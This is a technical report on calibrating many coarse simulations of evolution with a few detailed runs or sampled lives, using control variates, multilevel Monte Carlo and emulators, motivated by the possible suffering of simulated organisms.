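# Calibrating coarse simulations of evolution with a few detailed lives

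## Why simulated evolution might cause suffering, and what calibration means

A simulation of evolution is a computer model in which a population passes on its traits, with small variations, over many generations, while selection and chance determine which traits spread. The least detailed models represent organisms only as quantities in an equation, while the most detailed would simulate every animal's nervous system. Calibration means using a small amount of detailed simulation to correct or tune a large amount of coarse simulation. Engineers do this to save computing time. There may be another reason to do it when simulating evolution, because an animal simulated down to its neurons might be able to suffer.

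Suppose a biologist wants to know how often cooperation evolves. She starts with a population of small foraging animals that keep all their food to themselves, and asks in what share of possible histories their descendants end up feeding one another. She has to decide how finely to simulate the animals. If each one is a line in a table with a fixed chance of sharing, the runs need little computation and almost certainly hurt nobody, but she chose those chances herself, so the answer may be little more than her own guess. If each animal has a brain that responds to hunger, injury and its neighbours' behaviour, the simulation determines whether the animals share, and she has better grounds to trust the result, but the simulated animals may really be hungry. She can't remove the hunger, since selection works by having some animals die early or fail to breed.

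### The range of detail

The coarsest option is an equation for gene frequencies, which doesn't simulate any individual organisms. If a fraction p of the population carries a gene for sharing food, carriers leave f offspring on average, and the average for the whole population is F, then the fraction of carriers in the next generation is p × f / F. With p at 0.20, f at 1.1 and F at 1.0, that fraction rises to 0.22.

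A somewhat finer model sorts the population into groups of identical individuals, such as three thousand young sharers in one valley and eight hundred old non-sharers in the next, and updates the size of each group as animals age, breed and die. A still finer model represents each animal separately, with its own position, energy store and short list of rules, such as "share with a neighbour who shared last time". Offspring inherit these rules, which can mutate.

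In a fine-grained simulation, each individual's behaviour comes from the activity of its simulated nervous system rather than from a hand-written rule. The modeller could also simulate the molecules inside each neuron, but that would take far more computation.

Existing work falls between these types. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a virtual world at Harvard's Kempner Institute with 10,000 evolving agents on a grid of 1024 by 1024 cells. The agents had sensory inputs but no explicit goals or reward signals, and behaviours such as long-distance resource gathering still emerged. Rich sensory inputs and a large, stable environment were key to that result. This is some evidence that detail can change what evolves, but it comes from one family of grid worlds, and the biologist can't tell from it how much detail a simulation needs for cooperation to evolve.

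In this report, a coarse run is a simulation that represents organisms as equations, groups or simple rules. A detailed run simulates a whole evolving population in enough detail that its organisms might be sentient (able to feel). A detailed life is one organism simulated in that detail from birth to death. The border between coarse and detailed depends on which theory of sentience is right, so nobody can say exactly where it lies.

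### Why one run is not enough

A single run shows only whether cooperation evolved that time. Genetic drift, changes of climate, mass extinctions and one-off innovations can all make the next run turn out differently. To estimate how often cooperation evolves, the biologist has to repeat the run N times, and her standard error, the typical distance between her estimate and the true value, falls only as 1/√N. If cooperation evolves in 30 percent of histories, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points after a hundred runs, 0.46 after ten thousand, and 0.046 after a million. Each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many runs, and so a hundred times as much suffering if the runs are detailed and the animals in them can suffer.

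In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Bradford Saad (2023) gives another case where the question is how often something happens. Some philosophers argue that human moral beliefs are suspect because evolution could easily have produced different ones. Researchers could test this premise by simulating evolution under a range of conditions that yield human-like creatures and checking whether their moral beliefs differ. Saad lists simulated evolutionary history among the kinds of research that might contain vast numbers of suffering minds, and expects researchers who wanted frequency data to run such simulations many times.

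In *Welfare Biology and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dawn Drescher (2026) roughly estimates how much experience a simulation could contain if it replayed the last 500 million years of evolution neuron by neuron. Drescher assumes the simulator is a future superintelligence that can use the sun's whole output for computing. About 10^22 animals, mostly nematodes and arthropods, are alive at any moment, and 500 million years is about 1.6 × 10^16 seconds, so one run would contain on the order of 10^38 organism-seconds of potential experience. A million runs would contain on the order of 10^44, which Earth's present biosphere would need some 500 trillion years to accumulate. On Drescher's assumptions, one run would take about three weeks of computing and a million would take about 50,000 years.

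This estimate is one author's rough arithmetic, and it measures time rather than suffering. It counts a second of a nematode's life the same as a second of an ape's, and a second of rest the same as a second of being eaten. Drescher presents it as the high end. A simulator who cared only about the values of one civilization could simulate a few thousand minds in detail and fill in the rest coarsely. The large figure applies to a simulator who studies the evolutionary dynamics, for instance how neural-level interactions give rise to cooperation. Drescher says statistical interpolation defeats the purpose of such a study. That seems too quick, because it depends on how closely coarse runs track detailed ones, which a researcher can measure on a small sample.

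### Whether simulated animals could suffer

All of this assumes that simulated organisms can suffer. If they can't, organism-seconds matter only as computing time, and the biologist should simulate in as much detail as her computing resources allow.

The main reason to think simulated animals could suffer is that a good enough simulation of a nervous system would do what the nervous system does, and many philosophers and scientists think feeling depends on what a brain does rather than what it is made of. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to sentient AI, and he gives the example of OpenWorm, which aims to emulate a worm's entire nervous system. *The edge of sentience in AI*, a blog summary of Birch's book, adds artificial evolution as a separate route, since some form of sentience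 could evolve without anyone designing it. A detailed simulation of evolution would combine the two routes. The main reason for doubt is that feeling may occur only in living bodies. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* reports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's argument that consciousness is a property of living biological systems and not of computation. If he is right, no amount of added detail would make a simulated animal feel anything. No existing experiment settles the question, and *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on animal and AI consciousness, opens by listing what is still unknown, including what consciousness is, what it does and whether it comes in degrees.

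Saad puts the chance that large-scale simulations with conscious minds become feasible at about 60 percent, provided that technological progress does not halt in the next century. If they do become feasible, he gives about a 60 percent chance that people run them at scale intentionally, about 40 percent that people run them at scale without believing that they contain conscious minds, and about 25 percent that nobody runs them at scale. The first two could both happen. Multiplying the chance of feasibility by the chance of unwitting use gives about a one in four chance of large-scale unwitting use. These are one philosopher's judgments about social simulations with tens of thousands of interacting minds, not simulations of evolution. It isn't clear whether the figure for evolution should be higher or lower, because worms and insects would be easier to simulate than people, but it is less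 certain that they feel anything.

In his 2003 paper on whether we live in a simulation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already considered that advanced civilizations might all prohibit simulations of their ancestors because of the suffering inside them. He set the idea aside because it is not clear that creating a human race is immoral. Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, objects that this reply implicitly treats only beings with human characteristics as morally relevant. The objection matters more for evolution than for ancestor simulations, because nearly all the animals in Drescher's replay are invertebrates, and whatever value a human history might have does little to justify any suffering of theirs. Gualeni also asks what follows if morally relevant beings emerge from a simulation that was never supposed to produce them.

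### Bias, variance and correlation

We need three statistical terms to judge whether a few detailed runs can stand in for many. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only five histories are possible, all equally likely, and the biologist measures the percentage of the population that cooperates at the end. The figures are invented.

| History | Coarse run | Detailed run | Coarse minus detailed |
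|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| E | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Average | 53 | 40 | 13 |

She wants the average of the detailed column, which is 40. The coarse runs average 53. That 13-point gap is their *bias*, and more coarse runs will not shrink it, because they would only estimate the coarse average more precisely.

One detailed run of a history she picks at random has no bias, because the possible answers average 40, but she may get 20 or 60. *Variance* measures this scatter as the average squared distance from the mean. Here it is 200, so a typical miss is about 14 points. Averaging four independent detailed runs would halve the typical miss to 7 but involve four times the suffering.

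*Correlation*, written ρ, measures how closely the two columns rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1. Here it is 0.94 even though the coarse figure is too high in every history, because correlation doesn't measure whether the values match.

The biologist can use the correlation. Coarse runs take little compute, so she can find out that they average 53. She then picks one history, runs it both coarsely and in detail, and subtracts the gap between the two results from 53. History A gives her 53 − 15 = 38. History D gives the least accurate answer, 48. The five possible answers still average 40, so she has added no bias, but their variance is 26 instead of 200, about what she would get by averaging nearly eight independent detailed runs.

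The coarse result serves here as a control variate, a quantity that takes little compute to produce and reduces the variance of the biologist's estimate because it is correlated with the quantity she wants. *Multifidelity linear regression for scientific machine learning from scarce data* (2024) states that the stronger the correlation, the greater the reduction. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026) explains that the coarse and detailed models must share randomly sampled inputs. If the biologist compared a coarse run of one history with a detailed run of another, independently chosen history, the variance would be 406, twice what she gets from a lone detailed run. In simulations of a bridge or a wing, the shared input might be a load or a wind speed. Defining "the same history" takes more thought when two simulations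 of evolution differ in what they treat as an organism.

This kind of plan is called a multifidelity design, where fidelity means how accurately a model predicts the quantity of interest. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) shows that the standard estimator is unbiased for the average of the detailed model. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) adds that it stays unbiased even when the coarse models are wrong. But the estimate is unbiased only with respect to the detailed model, so if the simulated brains misrepresent real ones, the correction moves the coarse answer towards a wrong value. Unbiasedness also describes the average over many repetitions of the study, so someone who runs it once may still draw history D.

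### Sampling runs and sampling lives

"A few detailed simulations" can mean two quite different things, and the guarantee just described covers only one of them.

Suppose the biologist does a hundred thousand coarse runs, picks twenty of the starting conditions at random, and simulates those twenty populations again in full detail from the first generation to the last. She has sampled whole runs, and each detailed run gives the level of cooperation, which is the quantity she cares about. She can therefore compare each one directly with the coarse run that had the same starting conditions, and use the differences to correct the coarse average.

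Or suppose she simulates a thousand single animals from birth to death, in a range of situations, and records how often a hungry one shares food and how many of its young survive. She builds those rates into the coarse model's rules and then runs only the coarse model. She never sees a detailed population evolve, so she has no detailed result to subtract from the coarse one, and an error in the rules can compound undetected over thousands of generations. The animals also change as they evolve, so a rule she learned from the founders may not fit their distant descendants. And because cooperation involves other animals, a sampled animal may behave differently among coarse neighbours than it would among detailed ones, but giving it detailed neighbours means simulating more than one life.

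In return, she simulates far fewer animals. Drescher assumes an average life of about 10^4 seconds, under three hours, because most offspring die very young. Dividing 10^38 organism-seconds by that figure gives roughly 10^34 lives in a single detailed run at the scale of the biosphere. The biologist's own runs could be much smaller, but even a few can include an enormous number of animals. With 10,000 animals per generation over 1,000 generations, one run includes ten million lives, and twenty runs include two hundred million.

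### Three positions and a missing literature

Defenders of multifidelity designs hold that many coarse runs, combined with a small detailed sample of runs or lives, can give a trustworthy answer with a small fraction of the suffering that fully detailed runs might cause. Some critics hold that nobody should simulate any detailed lives, and that researchers should rely on coarse runs and what they can learn from real organisms. Others hold that every run should be detailed, because a coarse model may leave out what decides the outcome.

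A brief search found no published multifidelity design that aims to limit suffering, so the argument has to draw on separate literatures, chiefly statistics, population genetics and the ethics of animal research. In the statistical work, cost usually means computing. *Active Learning for a Recursive Non-Additive Emulator for Multi-Fidelity Computer Experiments* (2023), on emulators (statistical models that predict the outputs of simulations nobody has run), assigns each level of detail a cost per run, for example in CPU hours, and assumes that the cost is above zero and rises with the detail. One could replace the hours with expected suffering, though the paper doesn't discuss this use. The assumption that the cost is above zero might then fail, because a coarse run might contain no suffering. In that case, only the computing budget would limit how many coarse runs the biologist should do.

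The nearest match was *Predicting the behavior of interacting humans by fusing data from multiple sources* (2014), which extends multifidelity methods to experiments on people. It combines a little data from demanding, realistic simulations with plenty of data from less demanding ones whose test subjects have had less training. It accounts for the computing, money, and human and technological resources that a realistic experiment takes, but not for anything the subjects undergo.

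## Correcting many coarse runs with a few detailed runs

The best argument for calibration is that a coarse model can be badly wrong without biasing the estimate, as long as the biologist picks whole histories at random to run in detail. She doesn't need to show that her simple rules describe animals well, or even know in which direction they are wrong. A poor coarse model only makes the estimate less precise, so she has to run more histories in detail.

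### Combining the two kinds of run

The biologist draws m1 histories at random and simulates each one coarsely. A history here is a set of starting conditions and chance events that both kinds of simulation can share. She then picks m0 of these histories at random and simulates them again in detail. That gives her three averages: the detailed outcome over the m0 histories, the coarse outcome over the same m0 histories, and the coarse outcome over all m1. With two models, the estimator in *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* comes to

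estimate = (detailed mean over m0) + α × (coarse mean over m1 − coarse mean over m0)

where α is a weight that she chooses.

In the five invented histories from the previous section, cooperation averages 40 percent in detailed runs and 53 percent in coarse ones. Suppose the biologist's many coarse runs also average 53, and she runs histories A, C and D in detail. Their detailed outcomes are 20, 40 and 50, which average 36.7. Their coarse outcomes are 35, 60 and 55, which average 50. Going by the coarse runs, these three histories are 3 points less favourable to cooperation than usual, so she should raise her detailed average. With α at 0.92, she adds 2.8 points and gets 39.4, which is much closer to 40 than 36.7 is.

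### Why a wrong coarse model adds no bias

Imagine that she repeats the whole study many times with fresh random histories. The detailed mean over m0 histories will average out to the true detailed mean, μ_hi. Both coarse means will average out to the same number, μ_lo, because both come from randomly drawn histories and differ only in how noisy they are. Writing E[...] for the average over all these repetitions,

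E[estimate] = μ_hi + α × (μ_lo − μ_lo) = μ_hi

The coarse average cancels, so its value doesn't affect the average of the estimate. It is 53 in the example, but the estimate would still average 40 if it were 5 or 95. The proof also doesn't use the correlation, so the estimate would be unbiased even if the coarse runs were pure noise, although any nonzero weight would then make the estimate vary more.

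The proof depends on how she picks the histories. If she runs in detail only those whose coarse runs looked interesting, the coarse mean over m0 no longer has expected value μ_lo, and the two terms no longer cancel. She also has to choose α without looking at the runs she is about to combine, which is harder than it sounds.

A researcher who uses only the coarse model has no comparable guarantee. Mathematicians have proved upper limits on the bias of some simulations, but Anderson and Higham (2012), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo for Continuous Time Markov Chains*, judged such limits for simulations of chemical reactions typically too loose, or too hard to compute, to be much use in practice. A useful limit seems even less likely for a hand-written rule about when a hungry animal shares food, because the rule doesn't approximate anything as definite as the known equations that the chemical simulations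 approximate.

### How many runs of each kind

An unbiased estimate can still miss by a lot. Let σ_hi and σ_lo be the standard deviations of the detailed and coarse outcomes (the square roots of their variances), and ρ their correlation. The variance of the estimate is

σ_hi²/m0 + (1/m0 − 1/m1) × (α²σ_lo² − 2αρσ_hiσ_lo)

The first term is the variance she would get from the m0 detailed runs alone. The second is what the coarse runs add or take away. It is lowest when

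α = ρσ_hi/σ_lo

which is where the 0.92 above came from. At that weight the second bracket equals −ρ²σ_hi². If r = m1/m0 is the number of coarse runs per detailed run, the variance becomes

(σ_hi²/m0) × (1 − ρ² + ρ²/r)

More coarse runs shrink the last term, but they also cost something. The algebra works for any cost that adds up over runs, so the biologist can count expected suffering, although the survey's authors counted only computing. Let w be the suffering ratio, the expected suffering in one coarse run divided by that in one detailed run. In units of one detailed run, her study then involves m0 × (1 + wr) of suffering. Multiplying this by the variance and finding the r that makes the product smallest gives

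r = √(ρ²/(w(1 − ρ²)))

She should do more coarse runs per detailed run when they track the detailed ones closely, and fewer when they involve more suffering.

Suppose she wants an answer as precise as 1,000 detailed runs would give. She estimates from pilot work that ρ is 0.95, and she guesses that a coarse run involves a ten-thousandth of the suffering in a detailed one, so w is 0.0001. Then r is about 304, and she needs about 100 detailed runs and 30,600 coarse ones. The coarse runs together involve about as much suffering as three detailed runs, so the total suffering is about 10.4 percent of what 1,000 detailed runs would involve.

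She doesn't have to get r exactly right. If she does half as many coarse runs per detailed run, she needs 103 detailed runs instead of 100, and the total rises from 10.4 to 10.5 percent. The correlation matters far more, as this table shows for the same target and w.

| ρ | Detailed runs | Coarse runs | Suffering, as % of 1,000 detailed runs | Detailed runs if coarse runs cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
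| 0.5 | 754 | 43,600 | 75.9 | 750 |
| 0.8 | 365 | 48,600 | 37.0 | 360 |
| 0.9 | 194 | 40,000 | 19.8 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 30,600 | 10.4 | 98 |
| 0.99 | 21 | 14,900 | 2.3 | 20 |
| 0.995 | 11 | 10,900 | 1.2 | 10 |

The design can also fail to save anything. The survey gives a condition for the combination to beat detailed runs alone, which for two models reduces to ρ > 2√w/(1 + w). Any correlation above 0.02 helps at least slightly when w is 0.0001, but the correlation has to exceed about 0.57 when w is 0.1. Nobody knows w for a simulation of evolution, and a later section discusses the consequences.

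### The floor under the number of detailed runs

The last column of the table gives a lower limit on the detailed runs needed, however many coarse runs the biologist does. If coarse runs caused no suffering and took no computing, she could do infinitely many and the term ρ²/r would vanish, but she would still need a share 1 − ρ² of the original detailed runs. With ρ at 0.95, that is 97.5 out of 1,000, so in the worked example she is already within three runs of the limit.

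ρ² is the share of the variation in detailed outcomes that a straight-line fit to the coarse outcomes can predict. More coarse runs can average out that share. The rest comes from whatever happens in a detailed run that is not reflected in its coarse partner, and only more detailed runs can average it out.

So "a few detailed runs" is accurate only when the correlation is very high. To go from 1,000 detailed runs to 10, she needs a ρ of about 0.995. At 0.9, which many scientists would consider impressive for a simple model and a complicated one, she still needs 190 runs. At ten million lives per run, as in the earlier example, that is 1.9 billion lives. This is far fewer than 10 billion, but someone who objects to simulated suffering as such will still consider it a large number.

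### Adding levels in between

If no single coarse model correlates at 0.995, a chain of models might still get close. Multilevel Monte Carlo starts from the coarsest model and adds a correction for each step up in detail. The mathematician Mike Giles developed it for problems in finance, and Giles (2023), in *An introduction to Multilevel Monte Carlo methods*, explains it with what mathematicians call a telescoping sum. With a coarse, a middle and a detailed model it reads

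E[detailed] = E[coarse] + E[middle − coarse] + E[detailed − middle]

The coarse and middle averages are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave the detailed average. The biologist estimates each of the three parts from its own independent batch of histories. She runs each history in the second batch in both the coarse and middle models, and each history in the third batch in both the middle and detailed models.

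Let V be the variance of one of these parts and C the suffering involved in one run or pair of runs. If she does N of them, that part adds V/N to her total variance and N × C to the total suffering. She has divided the runs well when a little more suffering would reduce the variance by the same amount in every part. Otherwise, she could reduce the variance for the same total suffering by moving runs from one part to another. The reduction per unit of extra suffering is about V/(N²C), which is equal across parts when N is proportional to √(V/C).

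In an invented example, the outcomes of all three models have a variance of 200, a run of the middle model involves a hundredth of the suffering of a detailed run, and the goal is again to match the precision of 1,000 detailed runs.

| Part | Variance V | Suffering C per run or pair | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 200 | 0.0001 | 14,200 |
| Middle minus coarse | 20 | 0.0101 | 450 |
| Detailed minus middle | 2 | 1.01 | 14 |

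The total is about 20 detailed runs' worth of suffering. Without the middle model, and assuming the two corrections are uncorrelated, she would need 113 detailed runs and the total would be about 117.

This doesn't get round the floor. A variance of 2 between the detailed and middle outcomes means that they correlate at 0.995, so the example assumes that someone has built a simulation that tracks the detailed one that closely with a hundredth of the suffering. Giles asks for a sequence of models in which accuracy and computation both rise while the difference between neighbours shrinks. Engineers get such a sequence by repeatedly halving a time step. In evolution the steps would run from equations to groups to individuals to nervous systems, and the differences may not shrink. A simulated brain may also have to be nearly complete before it tracks the full one at 0.995, and by then it may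 be able to suffer nearly as much.

The multilevel estimate also has no weights. *Multi-fidelity and multi-level Monte Carlo methods for kinetic models of traffic flow* (2025) obtains it from the multifidelity estimator by setting every weight to 1. This works well when neighbouring models behave alike, but otherwise it can increase the variance. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* shows that the unweighted estimate has a higher variance than the same number of detailed runs on their own if ρ is below half of σ_lo/σ_hi. For two models with equal spread, the threshold is 0.5. If the coarse outcomes are spread twice as widely as the detailed ones, no correlation is high enough for the unweighted version to help. A coarse model of evolution could easily produce too much spread, for instance by letting cooperation either take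 over completely or die out when detailed populations settle somewhere in between. Choosing the best α for each model avoids this problem, because α shrinks when the coarse outcomes are too widely spread.

Newer methods also use several coarse models at once. Approximate control variates allow more freedom in which histories the models share, and multilevel best linear unbiased estimators choose all the weights together by solving a regression problem. Even with many coarse runs, the older multilevel and multifidelity estimators can do no better than a single one of their coarse models allows, whereas approximate control variates and some of the regression-based estimators can combine information from several. This may be the more realistic way for the biologist to reduce the error that remains however many coarse runs she adds. She might have one coarse model that handles kinship well and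 another that handles food shortages well. Even if neither has a correlation above 0.9 with the detailed runs, the two together might predict much more than either does alone.

### Making paired runs share their luck

All these gains depend on running both models on the same histories, as the five-history example showed. Giles pairs runs by feeding the same random numbers to both simulations, so that a lucky run of one model is matched with a lucky run of the other.

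Pairing the runs is simple when both models use random numbers in the same way, but harder when they simulate separate events such as births and deaths. A birth in one population can change which random number goes to which later event in the other, so the runs are no longer properly paired. Anderson and Higham solved this problem for populations of reacting molecules, whose numbers rise and fall at random much as animal populations do.

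Their introductory example has two streams of random events with average rates of 13.1 and 13 per unit of time, which can represent births per day in a detailed and a coarse population. If the biologist generates the two streams separately, the variance of the difference between the two counts after t days is 26.1t. Instead, she can generate one stream at a rate of 13 and count each of its births in both populations, then generate a second stream at a rate of 0.1 and count its births only in the detailed population. Each population still has births at the right rate, but the difference between the counts comes only from the second stream, so its variance is 0.1t, which is 261 times smaller. If the rates vary over time, the shared stream runs at whichever rate is lower at that moment, and the population with the higher rate gets the extra births.

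Anderson and Higham applied this coupling to every reaction in a chemical system. One of their tests was a model of a virus growing in a cell, with four kinds of molecule and six reactions. Two of the reactions, the production and decay of one protein, are far faster than the other four, so a detailed simulation uses nearly all its computing time on them. Their coarser model omits those two reactions and replaces the amount of protein with its long-run average. They coupled the other four reactions in the two models and used the coarse model as a control variate. To estimate the number of viruses after 20 days, the ordinary method took 75,000 detailed simulations and 24,800 seconds of computing, and gave 13.85 ± 0.07. The coupled method gave 13.91 ± 0.07 in about 1,120 seconds. For the same precision, the ordinary method took about 22 times as much computing time and simulated 60 times as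 many reactions.

This is encouraging for calibration, since the coarse model left out most of what happened in the cell and still tracked the result. But Anderson and Higham knew which processes were fast and could work out their average effect in advance. Their two models were also built from the same kinds of event, each with an explicit rate, which is harder to arrange for evolution. If two models both give every animal a birth rate and a death rate, the biologist can couple them in the same way. But a simulation of nervous systems has no explicit birth rate, because births depend on what the animals do. She can give both runs the same founders, weather and mutations, but she has no obvious way to match a particular birth in one to a particular birth in the other, and she would have to measure how long the runs stay alike.

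### A growing tumour corrected by an equation

*Variance-reduced simulation of stochastic agent-based models for tumor growth* (Lejon, Mortier and Samaey, 2015) comes closer to the biologist's situation, because it compares a simulation of individual cells with an equation for the whole population. Each simulated cell had a position, a stage in its division cycle and internal levels of certain proteins. It moved partly at random, divided faster where oxygen was plentiful, and could die if it went without oxygen for too long. A tumour is an evolving population in a loose sense, although this model followed its growth and not the selection of new traits.

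They wanted the coarse model to be an equation for the density of cells at each point, but they couldn't write one that included division and death, because those depend on what happens inside each cell. So they used an equation that covers only movement. They then ran the full simulation alongside a reduced one in which cells move but never divide or die, and coupled the two. The equation gives the average behaviour of the reduced simulation without any sampling, so the only random runs they needed were the coupled pairs.

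They report significantly lower variance, with little computing beyond that needed to solve the equation, both in early tumours and in tumours that had grown blood vessels. The published version, *Variance-Reduced Simulation of Multiscale Tumor Growth Modeling* (Samaey, Lejon and Mortier, 2017), makes the same claim for several biological scenarios.

So a coarse model can be useful even if it omits births and deaths, but a biologist simulating evolution may benefit less from such a model. Coupling to an equation for movement cancels the randomness in movement, but not the randomness in which cells divide or die, because nothing in the equation corresponds to it. In a simulation of evolution, drift and selection happen through who breeds and who dies early, which probably also accounts for much of the variation between histories. A coarse model of evolution would therefore have to track births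 and deaths.

Giles reports savings in computing time of at least a factor of 100 for simulations of chemical reactions and for some physical problems with random inputs. People in those fields have spent years finding good pairings of coarse and detailed simulations. Nobody has measured the savings for detailed simulations of evolution, which don't yet exist.

### The cost of pilot runs

To choose α and r, the biologist needs to know the correlation and the two standard deviations, which she can't learn without detailed runs. The usual solution is a pilot study, in which she runs both models on a separate set of histories, estimates these quantities, and treats the estimates as exact. Coons, Jivani and Huan (2026), in *Active Pilot Sampling for Multi-Fidelity Estimation in Stochastic Optimization*, point out that a pilot can use up many detailed runs before the main study begins, and that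 a small one can give poor weights and a poor division of runs.

In the worked example, 20 pilot pairs would raise the number of detailed runs from 100 to 120 and the total suffering from 10.4 to about 12.4 percent, and would give her only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.95 and outcomes are roughly normally distributed, a typical 95 percent confidence interval from 20 pairs runs from about 0.88 to 0.98. She would need about 240 detailed runs at a correlation of 0.88 and about 40 at 0.98, so she could plan for 100 and later find that she should have done twice as many.

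An error in the weight α also matters more when the correlation ρ is higher. If α is off by 10 percent, she needs about 9 percent more detailed runs to compensate when ρ is 0.95, but nearly twice as many, about 21 instead of 11, when ρ is 0.995. A tiny pilot is therefore least adequate for the designs expected to need the fewest detailed runs.

Reusing the pilot histories in the final estimate avoids extra runs but introduces bias, as Coons and colleagues note. The guarantee of unbiasedness assumes that the weights are independent of the runs in the final estimate, and a weight that the biologist fitted to those same runs will partly reflect their chance variation. The bias shrinks as the number of detailed runs grows. It would usually be minor with 100 runs but could matter with ten, and unbiasedness was the main reason for choosing this design.

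She has a few ways to keep the guarantee without a large pilot:

- She can fix α at 1 before she starts. In the five-history example with a known coarse average, this gives a variance of 26 instead of the 24.8 that the best weight would give. It is a good choice when the two models have similar spread and she expects a high correlation.
- She can split her detailed runs into two halves, estimate α from each half and use it only on the other, with a separate batch of coarse runs for each. Every detailed run then counts towards the answer.
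- She can decide as she goes when to stop piloting. Coons and colleagues describe earlier methods that weigh the expected benefit of another pilot run against its cost.
- If she is asking the same question under many conditions, she can share pilot results between them.

Coons and colleagues developed a version of the last idea for engineers who compare many designs. They ran pilots at a few designs and fitted an emulator to predict how the models' outputs vary together at the others, choosing each new pilot where the prediction was least certain and mattered most. Their method did better than detailed simulation alone and simpler pilot schemes, even counting the computation used by the pilots, both on a standard test problem and in choosing where and when to measure a spreading contaminant. A biologist who wants to know how often cooperation evolves in twenty different climates could do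 the same, provided the correlation changes smoothly from one climate to the next.

Giles's standard procedure is less suited to her problem. It runs 1,000 samples at each of the first few levels to estimate their variances, then extrapolates to the more detailed levels. With only two models, the second level is already the detailed one, so estimating its variance would take the 1,000 detailed runs she is trying to avoid. With a longer chain of models she could extrapolate, but that relies on the variances falling at a steady rate from level to level. They do when each level halves the time step, but there is no reason to expect this when the levels range from a rule to a brain.

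Rounding is another difficulty when there are only a few detailed runs. The formulas for dividing up the runs give fractions, which people usually round down. This hardly matters when the ideal number of detailed runs is 100.5, but when it is 1.9, rounding down removes nearly half of them. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* warns that simple rounding can be far from the best choice when each detailed run takes up a large part of the budget. It proposes a greedy method for finding good whole numbers, and gives exact formulas for a wide class of estimators that previously needed numerical optimisation.

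### Correlation in the statistic she wants

The biologist originally asked in what share of histories cooperation evolves. Each run gives a yes or no to that question, but the correlation of 0.95 above is between percentages of cooperators. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* stresses that the models must correlate in the statistic the researcher is estimating, and that a high correlation in the raw output is not enough. Here, that means cooperation has to evolve in the same histories in the coarse and detailed runs.

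The loss can be large. Suppose that the percentages follow a normal distribution in both models, and that she counts a run as a yes when it is above that model's median. If the percentages correlate at 0.95, the yes-or-no outcomes correlate at only about 0.80, because many histories lie near the median, where small differences between the models can put them on opposite sides. The drop is steeper for rare outcomes. Even at the median, she would need about 370 detailed runs to match 1,000, rather than 100. Giles also lists sudden jumps in the outcome as a known problem for multilevel methods, though one that people now have a lot of experience handling.

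She can sometimes avoid this by measuring the average percentage of animals that cooperate at the end, instead of how often cooperation wins. The average needs far fewer detailed runs, and for some purposes it is just as useful. She should choose which one to measure before she estimates the correlation, because the pilot has to measure the same thing as the main study.

### A detailed model worth matching

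The estimate is unbiased relative to the detailed model, so its usefulness depends on how accurate that model is. The *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* defines a high-fidelity model as one that is accurate enough for the task. Engineers can check a bridge model's accuracy against real bridges. The biologist simulating the evolution of nervous systems could compare the behaviour of single simulated animals with that of real ones, but she doesn't have a thousand real evolutionary histories to compare with her thousand simulated ones.

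This uncertainty is also a reason to do fewer detailed runs. Giles writes the mean squared error of a simulation study as the variance plus the square of the bias. Suppose the detailed model is off from real evolution by 5 percentage points and its outcomes have a variance of 200. An estimate with the precision of 1,000 detailed runs will typically miss the truth by 5.02 points, and one with the precision of 100 will miss by 5.20. At a correlation of 0.95, she can reach that lower precision with about ten detailed runs and 3,100 coarse ones. The other ninety detailed runs in the original plan would reduce her typical error by less than 0.2 points.

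## Setting the rules of a coarse run from sampled lives

A hundred detailed runs of ten million lives each still contain a billion lives. The biologist needs far fewer if she samples individual lives instead and uses them to set the coarse run's rule for how many offspring each type of animal leaves in each kind of surroundings.

Suppose she picks 200 combinations of traits and surroundings and simulates 50 lives for each. That makes 10,000 detailed lives, a thousandth of the number in one detailed run and a hundred-thousandth of the number in the hundred runs. She can then do as many coarse runs as her computers allow without simulating another animal in detail.

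In exchange, the biologist gives up the guarantee that came with whole runs. The *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* contrasts multifidelity methods, which keep using the detailed model while they compute the answer, with traditional model reduction, where a researcher builds a faster substitute once and then relies on it alone. The answer is then only as accurate as the substitute allows. A coarse run with rules from sampled lives is closer to model reduction, unless the biologist keeps sampling more lives.

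### Predicting lives that nobody has simulated

Ten traits with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, so most animals in the coarse run will differ from all those she sampled. She needs an emulator to predict how many offspring they leave. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar animals in similar surroundings leave similar numbers of offspring on average. She supplies a starting guess for the average number, a typical distance between the guess and the truth, and a rule for how quickly two animals' averages become less alike as their traits diverge. She can estimate the last two from the sampled lives.

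Take a single trait, the share of its food that an animal gives away. Her starting guess μ is 1.0 offspring for every type, and she expects the truth to lie about s = 0.2 away from it. She then simulates so many animals that give away half their food that she can treat their average, y = 1.2, as exact. For another type whose offspring number has a correlation of c with that of the sampled type,

prediction = μ + c(y − μ)

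standard deviation = s√(1 − c²)

If c is 0.9 for animals that give away 60 percent, the emulator predicts 1.18 offspring, give or take 0.09. If c is 0.1 for animals that give away everything, it predicts 1.02, give or take 0.2. Far from any sampled animal, the emulator predicts her starting guess, with all her original uncertainty. Grosskopf (2018), in slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that researchers often set the starting guess to zero, but that using a trend instead can help with predictions outside the sampled range.

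The emulator's stated uncertainty assumes that the number of offspring varies smoothly between types. If animals starve once they give away more than 55 percent of their food, the true number drops sharply between two types that the emulator models as nearly identical, but it will still predict 1.18 with a small standard deviation.

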